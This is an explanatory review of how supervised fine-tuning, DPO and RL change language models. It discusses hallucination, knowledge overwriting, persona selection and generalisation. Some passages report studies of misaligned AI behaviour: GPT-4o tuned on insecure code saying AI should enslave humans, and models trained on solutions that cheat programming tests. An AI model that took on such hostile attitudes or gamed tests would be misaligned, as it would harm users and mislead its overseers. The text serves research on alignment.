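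where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions of the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how far two patterns overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar patterns. With enough such updates, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

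The formula gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but does not easily explain the effect of the number of facts. In the formula, the disturbance grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap. If the similarities in the table were the overlaps, this product would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for ten thousand recombined names, yet the identifiers did less damage. Similarities between activations often include a large component common to all text, so the relevant overlap for identifiers may be much smaller than the 0.45 in the table.

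Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts the model knew before tuning. Their results are good evidence that overwriting, rather than a habit of guessing, causes the loss of those facts. They don't show what the model does with a question it could never answer, which was Schulman's subject. The same training run can cause both overwriting and a habit of guessing.

#### Adding the model's earlier predictions to the loss

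The most successful remedy in the study changes the loss. The researchers trained on known facts for one pass, saved a copy of the model, and then trained on all the facts with

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The second term is the KL divergence between the saved copy's predictions and the model's. With this term, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The loss now depends partly on what the model predicted before it was trained on the new facts. It still doesn't depend on what is true, so the term would also tend to preserve the saved copy's mistakes.

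Training only the attention layers, by contrast, taught the model the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and the model kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. A developer who wants to teach only the format may prefer this method.

Ordinary instruction data does much less harm than a dataset half full of unknown facts. Training on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a fall of 7.4 points, but they measure it from the highest accuracy reached in any of their runs. The model ended at 85.2% with the extra loss term and at 86.0% with attention-only training, both above the base model's accuracy.

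### More detail than the model can supply

The answers in these experiments are a few words long. When a contractor writes a detailed chat answer, it is usually because they know the details or have looked them up. The loss rewards the model for matching that level of detail whether or not it has the same information.

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B after SFT on the long answers of the LIMA dataset. Asked what Einstein did after 1915, the model gave a list of works, which was the right form for the answer. The list began with a real paper on general relativity but went on to invented titles, including "On the Quantum Theory of the Zinc Atom" and the same title with silver in place of zinc.

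In one study, four experts compared responses from a model trained on the original LIMA answers with responses from a model trained on versions shortened by GPT-4. In 32.5% of cases, the model trained on the original answers invented something while extending its response and the other did not. In a further 18%, only the model trained on the original answers was wrong about the central facts. However, the experts had to use five fixed categories, none of which covered cases where only the model trained on short answers was wrong. The study therefore can't show how much training on shorter answers reduced errors overall.

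Ghosh and colleagues also compared training all of a model's weights with training only a small LoRA adapter. GPT-4 rated Llama 2 models with an adapter trained on 1,000 general examples as more factual than models fully trained on 326,000. The models with adapters even did better on medical questions than models fully trained on 52,000 medical examples. Adapter training changed a model's predictions mainly at the start of each sentence, while full training changed them throughout.

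They then asked experts to mark false or unhelpful phrases in the fully trained models' responses, and found about 72% of those phrases in the tuning data. One model named "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English and "atom" as the shortest. Its tuning data contained an answer about a basketball tournament in Spokane, known as Hooptown USA, and another about atoms. This resembles the interference between Bergadena and Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise found that learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

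The 72% would mean more alongside the share for phrases that the experts did not mark. That share could be similar, since many short phrases occur somewhere in a large dataset by chance. Adapters may also protect old knowledge mostly when they learn little that is new. When Kaplan and colleagues trained adapters of several sizes until they had learned the new facts, the models forgot nearly as much as with ordinary SFT.

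Developers have started to choose SFT data with the model's knowledge in mind. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did so for Llama 3 by keeping the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. Others give the model relevant documents along with the question, so it has to recall fewer facts.

Later training can also reward abstaining, but only with a suitable score. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training encourages hallucination when it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then does better by answering only if

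$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Any guess is worth making when $c = 0$, but when $c = 3$ the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

### The same code written for different reasons

The loss also does not depend on a writer's reasons. A programmer may write code with a security flaw out of carelessness, out of malice, or because a teacher asked for an example of bad code. The tokens can be identical in all three cases, so a model could lower its loss on them by becoming more like any of these writers.

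Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed how much this can matter in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which already answered questions, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant returns insecure code without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected open questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

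The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this version gave almost no hostile answers. If the loss leaves out the prompt, it counts the same tokens in both datasets. The difference in behaviour came from the context in which the model learned to predict them.

The effect has limits. The researchers selected the eight questions, and the model answered them normally about four times in five. It gave hostile answers more often when a question asked for a reply formatted like the training code, so the tuned model had not adopted one attitude for every situation.

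#### Inoculation prompting

Later in 2025, two groups turned the idea behind the control into a training method called inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

To illustrate the method, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompt that the assistant always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when that prompt was absent. The same method reduced the broad misalignment that followed training on narrow harmful tasks. In another paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on solutions written to cheat on programming tests. Asking for such solutions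 in the training prompts made the model cheat less often afterwards, and it still learned nearly as much about programming.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, and the SFT gradient shows why this would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first Spanish word of an answer has probability 0.01 under an ordinary prompt. The slope of the loss with respect to that word's logit is then −0.99, and one way to lower the loss is to make Spanish more likely under every prompt. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.98, the slope is only −0.02, so training does little to make Spanish more likely. Capital letters are still improbable, so training still teaches them. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they already brought out the behaviour strongly before training.

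The method requires the developer to know what is wrong with the data, since the instruction has to name it. The model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour on request, and a user's prompt that resembles the training instruction might trigger it.

### Selecting a character from pretraining

Surprise can explain why a prompt limits what a model learns, but not why training on insecure code leads a model to talk about enslaving humans. Marks and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic offer an explanation in their persona selection model, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, because it has to predict what each would write. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Fine-tuning shifts the model towards the character that best explains the training examples,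 and the model also takes on that character's other traits.

The idea has a simple mathematical form. Treat the model as a mixture of characters $c$ with weights $\pi_c$. After an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the weights become

$$\pi_c' = \frac{\pi_c\, p_c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{d} \pi_{d}\, p_{d}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose there are two characters, a helpful assistant with weight 0.99 and a malicious one with weight 0.01. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helpful one writes an insecure program with probability 0.05 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by ten, so after three examples its weight is about 0.91. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters write it with probability 0.9, and the weights stay the same. The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the results for both of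 Betley and colleagues' datasets and for inoculation prompting. Real training doesn't follow it exactly, since most of GPT-4o's answers were still normal after 6,000 examples.

Several findings about networks' internals support the account. *Story Imprinting* cites work from 2025 that found features for malicious characters in a base model and showed that they help cause emergent misalignment after tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for personality traits from the activations of base models at different points in pretraining. These directions appeared early, and adding one to the finished chat model's activations still changed how strongly the model showed that trait. Post-training therefore left at least some of the mechanisms for these traits in place.

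*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for the persona selection model because emotions in a text are as easy to detect in a base model's activations as in a tuned model's. This evidence is weaker than direct support because it shows only that pretraining teaches a model to represent emotions. The persona selection model requires that, but it could be true even if post-training selected no character.

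*Story Imprinting* itself complicates the account. It fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. Such stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant's character, so if the model only weighed evidence as the formula describes, the Assistant should change little. The result fits better if the model represents the Assistant and human characters with partly the same features, so that updating one also changes the other. Kaplan and colleagues explain the confusion of Milan with Bergadena in much the same way.

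Fine-tuning also seems to do more than the word "selection" suggests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put desired values into a character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary one scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning that tied the model to the character. Before that, the character's values barely showed in the model's behaviour, although a supporter of the persona account can reply that the character was already there and fine-tuning selected it.

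That reply points to the account's main weakness, which is that it can easily be made to fit a result after the fact. A careless programmer explains insecure code at least as well as a malicious one does, and nobody can list the characters in a model and the weight of each to predict which one training will select. The account also says that post-training "refines" the selected character, a word that allows almost any change.

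Some of what SFT teaches doesn't look like a character trait. Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics-trained model, for example, added hash signs to unrelated answers. No person or fictional character in the pretraining text is likely to write like that, so the model probably learned the habit directly from the training format. The persona account is more useful for explaining attitudes that tend to occur together in human writing, such as malice in code and malice in conversation.

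## Worse answers and the model's own mistakes, which the loss does not see

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. SFT can't use the same examples to teach a model what to avoid, because its loss raises the probability of every answer in the data. Other answers become less probable only because probabilities have to add up to 1.

That indirect pressure is the same on good and bad alternatives. Suppose a written answer about a medicine describes a child's dose as "small". Two models both give "small" a probability of 0.6, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to "low" and the other gives it to "large". Both have a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, on this token, and the slope for the alternative word is +0.4 in both. During sampling, however, the second model makes a dangerous mistake two times out of five, where the first writes a harmless synonym.

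### What each kind of training optimises

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of writers who would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the model's probability for that answer. The KL divergence from the data to the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence from the writers' distribution over answers, $p$, to the model's, $q$, is $\sum p \log(p/q)$. It is zero when the model matches the writers exactly and positive otherwise. The expected SFT loss on a whole answer equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the writers, so minimising one minimises the other. If 2% of the written answers are bad, the model with the lowest possible loss gives bad answers 2% of the time. An answer that nobody wrote has $p = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, however harmful it is.

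Preference tuning also uses a rejected answer. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model, usually from the end of SFT. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. The loss falls as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more than the fixed copy does.

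RL maximises the average reward $r$ of answers that the model itself writes:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)].$$

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

To compare the three objectives, suppose a model can answer the question about the capital of France in three ways, and treat each whole answer as a single choice. The last three columns of the table give each objective's slope with respect to each answer's logit at the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. Training raises the logit of an answer with a negative slope. For RL, the slope is that of $-J$, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

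| Answer | Probability | SFT on "Paris." | DPO, "Paris." preferred to "Lyon." | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| "The capital is Paris." | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.16 |
| "Lyon." | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.05 | +0.24 |

SFT lowers the second correct answer as strongly as the wrong one. DPO leaves that answer unchanged because it isn't part of the comparison. RL raises both correct answers, but it raises the more probable one more because the model writes it more often. The sizes are not comparable between columns, since developers choose a different learning rate for each method.

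### How raising one answer changes others

The table treats the three answers as independent, but in a real network they share parameters, so an update for one answer also affects others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the effect of one training step. If the model trains on input $x_u$ with target $y_u$, its log-probabilities for another input $x_o$ change by approximately

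$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u).$$

$G$ lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits, each equal to the predicted probability minus the target. $K$ measures how much the predictions for the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For longer answers, the input includes the part of the answer already written.

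They tested this account on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The training set had 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, and SFT used only the preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

| Response to a training prompt | Change in log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer | rises throughout |
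| A rephrasing of the preferred answer | rises slightly, then falls |
| The rejected answer | rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer to a different training prompt | rises throughout, more slowly |
| The preferred answer's words in random order | falls throughout |

Two opposing effects explain the curves. Learning the preferred answer tends to raise the probability of similar responses, while the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 tends to lower the probability of every response except the preferred one. As the model fits its target, the slopes shrink and the first effect weakens, so the second dominates. Scrambled words are so unlike the target that the first effect is always small for them.

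Shared parameters therefore keep some good alternatives probable for a while, but they do the same for bad ones. The probability of the rejected answer rose at first, even though that answer was never a training target. Training on one text can also affect texts with unrelated meanings. For example, training on one text by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts, whatever they were about. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), suggests that this broad early rise in probability helps explain why SFT alone may be insufficient for alignment.

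The probabilities of answers to other prompts keep rising because the model also trains on those answers directly, each with its own question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model may therefore borrow phrases from one answer to respond to another question, a kind of hallucination that does not require unfamiliar facts. The thesis illustrates this with a program that imports a function called `fscore` from a real software library that has no such function. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the models were still extremely unlikely to write any of the mismatched answers in full (their log-probabilities were below −100).

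#### A side effect of pushing answers down

DPO directly pushes down the probability of rejected answers, but this can also lower the probability of good ones. In the Paris and Lyon example, both answers are options for the same position, so the upward push on one and the downward push on the other have canceling effects on the third answer's logit. Real answers soon diverge, and at later positions in the rejected answer, DPO pushes its tokens down without pushing the preferred answer's tokens up in the same context.

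Suppose three tokens at such a position have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the update pushes down the third. A step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token's probability falls by more than half, even though that token was not in the rejected answer, and the token that was already most probable gains what the other two lose.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs, nearly every response they tracked became less probable, including preferred answers, while the summed log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. They suggest that this concentration of probability could make a model repeat phrases.

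To fix this, they used both the preferred and the rejected answers as SFT targets before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer so improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons with one that had ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, although its win rate with Claude as the judge fell to 54% after six passes. Training on worse answers can apparently help if a later stage makes those answers less likely again.

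### When the loss worsens and the answers improve

The loss compares a model with the writers' exact words, so it can worsen while the model's answers improve. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations worsened after the first pass, but further passes improved the reward model's scores and human ratings. They therefore chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when training LIMA.

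Suppose writers give two acceptable answers equally often and never give a third, bad answer. The table compares two models.

| Model | First acceptable answer | Second acceptable answer | Bad answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

Model B gives the bad answer half as often as model A, but its loss is more than three times as high, because it almost never gives the second acceptable answer. A person who reads one response per prompt would not notice the missing variety and would slightly prefer model B.

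Long fine-tuning can make a model more like B. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rephrasings of the preferred answer became less probable in later passes, and a held-out answer often uses wording that training has made less probable. This could plausibly explain the InstructGPT and LIMA results, though neither study tested it.

Human ratings are also an incomplete measure, because a rater may not notice that a model has become less reliable about facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model became less reliable in this way after 50 passes over unfamiliar facts. A developer deciding when to stop training should therefore check sampled responses and factual accuracy as well as the loss.

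### Continuing after a mistake

Held-out loss also doesn't test how the model continues its own text, because it uses teacher forcing, as training does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that most fine-tuning on a fixed dataset uses teacher forcing, so the usual form of DPO has the same limitation.

The gap matters most after a mistake. Suppose a model solving a maths problem writes that 7 × 8 is 54. In most written solutions, each line uses the result of the previous one, so a model that imitates them will keep using 54. To learn to go back, it would need training examples in which someone notices an error.

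As a rough calculation, suppose a model makes a mistake at one token in a thousand and writes 1,000 tokens. If it never recovers, an average of about 368 tokens come at or after the first mistake. If it returns to sound reasoning within ten tokens, only about 10 tokens are affected on average. The SFT loss could be almost the same in both cases, because error-free training answers contain no mistakes to recover from.

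A fine-tuned model may still be able to correct itself. People correct themselves in pretraining text, and Liu and colleagues found phrases of reconsideration, such as "wait", in DeepSeek-V3-Base's outputs before any RL. Developers can also add mistakes with corrections to their SFT data, masking the mistakes in the loss so that the model learns only the corrections. But the model may make different mistakes from the ones a writer thought of. In RL, the responses contain the model's own mistakes, and a response that recovers from one can earn a higher reward than a response that doesn't.

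### SFT and RL under changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether SFT and RL teach a rule that still works when the task changes. They gave a model practice with its own errors. After each attempt at a task, a program checked the answer and commented on it, and the next prompt included all the earlier attempts and comments.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt set their values to 11, 12 and 13. A second task was navigating city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version.

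The researchers gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, all under the changed rule.

| Task | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
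| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL also did better when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. Training on black cards with RL raised the model's success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training on routes in New York with RL raised its success rate at navigating other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

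These differences are large, but "memorizes" is too strong a word for them. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, whereas these tests measure accuracy under new conditions. Every SFT example for a task used the same rule, so a model could minimise its loss without using the rule in the prompt. In navigation, a model that had learned to write only compass directions would score almost zero on a test that required "left" and "right", even if it had the route right. Mixing both rules into the SFT data would show whether SFT itself or the narrow data causes the failure. FLAN, which Wei and colleagues trained with SFT on dozens of tasks, improved on kinds of task absent from its data.

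RL also used data with a single rule, yet the model's scores rose. RL reinforces answers that the model already writes, so it may have been less likely to replace the model's existing ability to follow a new rule. Practice in revising answers probably helped too. With equal computation, scores under the changed card rule rose by 0.48 percentage points with one checking step and 5.99 points with ten. However, the model also used these steps in the test, and more attempts alone raise the chance of success.

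SFT was still necessary in this setup. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the base model without it, every run failed because the checking program could not score the model's long, unstructured responses. When RL started from a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, however, it could not restore performance under the changed rule.

#### Explanations based on the training data

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering what SFT trains on. RL with GRPO does some of this filtering automatically, because it learns only from questions the model solves on some attempts but not others. SFT trains on every example, including solutions far beyond the model's ability. The paper also notes that, for relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's outputs can beat RL at reasoning.

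### SFT as RL with a skewed weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the loss instead. They rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own answers. For a written answer $y^*$,

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The supervised fine-tuning gradient has the form of an RL gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the written answer exactly and 0 for anything else, multiplied by an extra weight of $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the written answer. If that probability is 0.001, the model would produce the answer on average once in a thousand attempts, and the weight would multiply the gradient from that one success by 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that the weight makes gradients excessively large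 for improbable answers, so the model overfits to them.

The equation is correct, but the claim about large gradients needs a qualification. SFT doesn't sample, and the weight of 1,000 exactly cancels the one-in-a-thousand chance. The slope for a token's logit never goes below −1, as in the earlier calculation for "Paris." SFT differs from RL in that it pushes hardest on improbable tokens.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability $p$ for that token. DFT treats this probability as a constant when computing the gradient, so the slope for the written token changes from $p - 1$ to $p(p - 1)$. They trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

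| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT beat SFT in every case, but the Qwen gains may not reflect new ability. Wu and colleagues used a chat template and sampled at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues gave the untuned Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B problems from similar benchmarks without a template and always took the most probable token (temperature 0), and it scored 33.1%. DFT concentrates probability on tokens the model already favours, so part of its gain may come from fewer bad choices during sampling. Testing all the models at temperature 0, with and without the template, would show how much of the gain remains.

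DFT also lacks one of SFT's main advantages, its strong push on improbable tokens. For the end-of-turn token in the "Paris." example, the slope would be only about $-10^{-11}$ instead of almost −1, so the model would practically never learn that ending.

GRAO, the method in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), keeps that advantage by combining both kinds of training in each update. It scores several of the model's own answers together with a written one, so the model has something to learn from even when all its attempts are bad. On data about helpful and harmless responses, the paper reports relative improvements of 57.7% over SFT and 5.2% over GRPO. The comparison with GRPO is more informative, because SFT had no access to the reward.

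### RL after SFT on wrong solutions

If SFT teaches the format of an answer and RL teaches which answers are correct, the SFT examples might not have to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using OLMo 2 1B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sorted the model's wrong solutions into six types of error, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step, and inserted errors of these types into the dataset's correct solutions.

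They varied the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. This produced 361 SFT models, including one trained on a clean dataset for comparison. They then trained each model with GRPO on the original problems, with rewards based on the correct answers. They also tried SFT on a handful of one-line sums, some of them nonsense such as "655 + 115 = 26". The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right.

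| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Corrupted GSM8K solutions only, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight correct sums | – | 60.9% |
| Eight wrong sums | – | 69.3% |
| None | – | 35.0% |

SFT trained the models to reproduce the errors, as its loss requires. Correct working with a wrong final answer did the most damage, and wrong working with a correct answer did the least. Yet after GRPO, even the worst of the 361 models was within 1.83 points of the one that started from correct solutions. Training on eight nonsensical sums prepared a model for GRPO better than training on thousands of correct solutions, perhaps because such light training left the model freer to try different methods.

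RL could recover because the model still solved a problem occasionally, and each success makes further ones more likely. After SFT, the worst model solved only about 0.04% of problems when given two attempts at each, or roughly one success per 5,000 attempts. GRPO ran for 40,000 steps with eight attempts per step, which would give about 64 successes at that rate.

Starting from wrong sums probably has no real advantage over starting from correct ones. The gap was more than eight points with eight examples, but across all dataset sizes, models that started from wrong sums never finished more than 1.06 points behind those that started from correct ones. Differences between individual runs could explain the remaining variation. The score for GRPO without SFT also depends partly on format, because the test accepted only answers in an exact format. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved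 80.1%, and models from every other starting point scored less than ten points higher.

Misra and colleagues suggest that developers could put less effort into removing reasoning errors from SFT data. That is reasonable only when a program can check the answers during RL, and their evidence comes from one small model and one easy dataset. Their result is compatible with Chu and colleagues' failure to repair a heavily fine-tuned model. Misra and colleagues used the same kind of problem for rewards and testing, so RL directly rewarded the ability they measured. Chu and colleagues rewarded answers under one rule and tested another, so a model that had begun ignoring the stated rule lost no reward for it.
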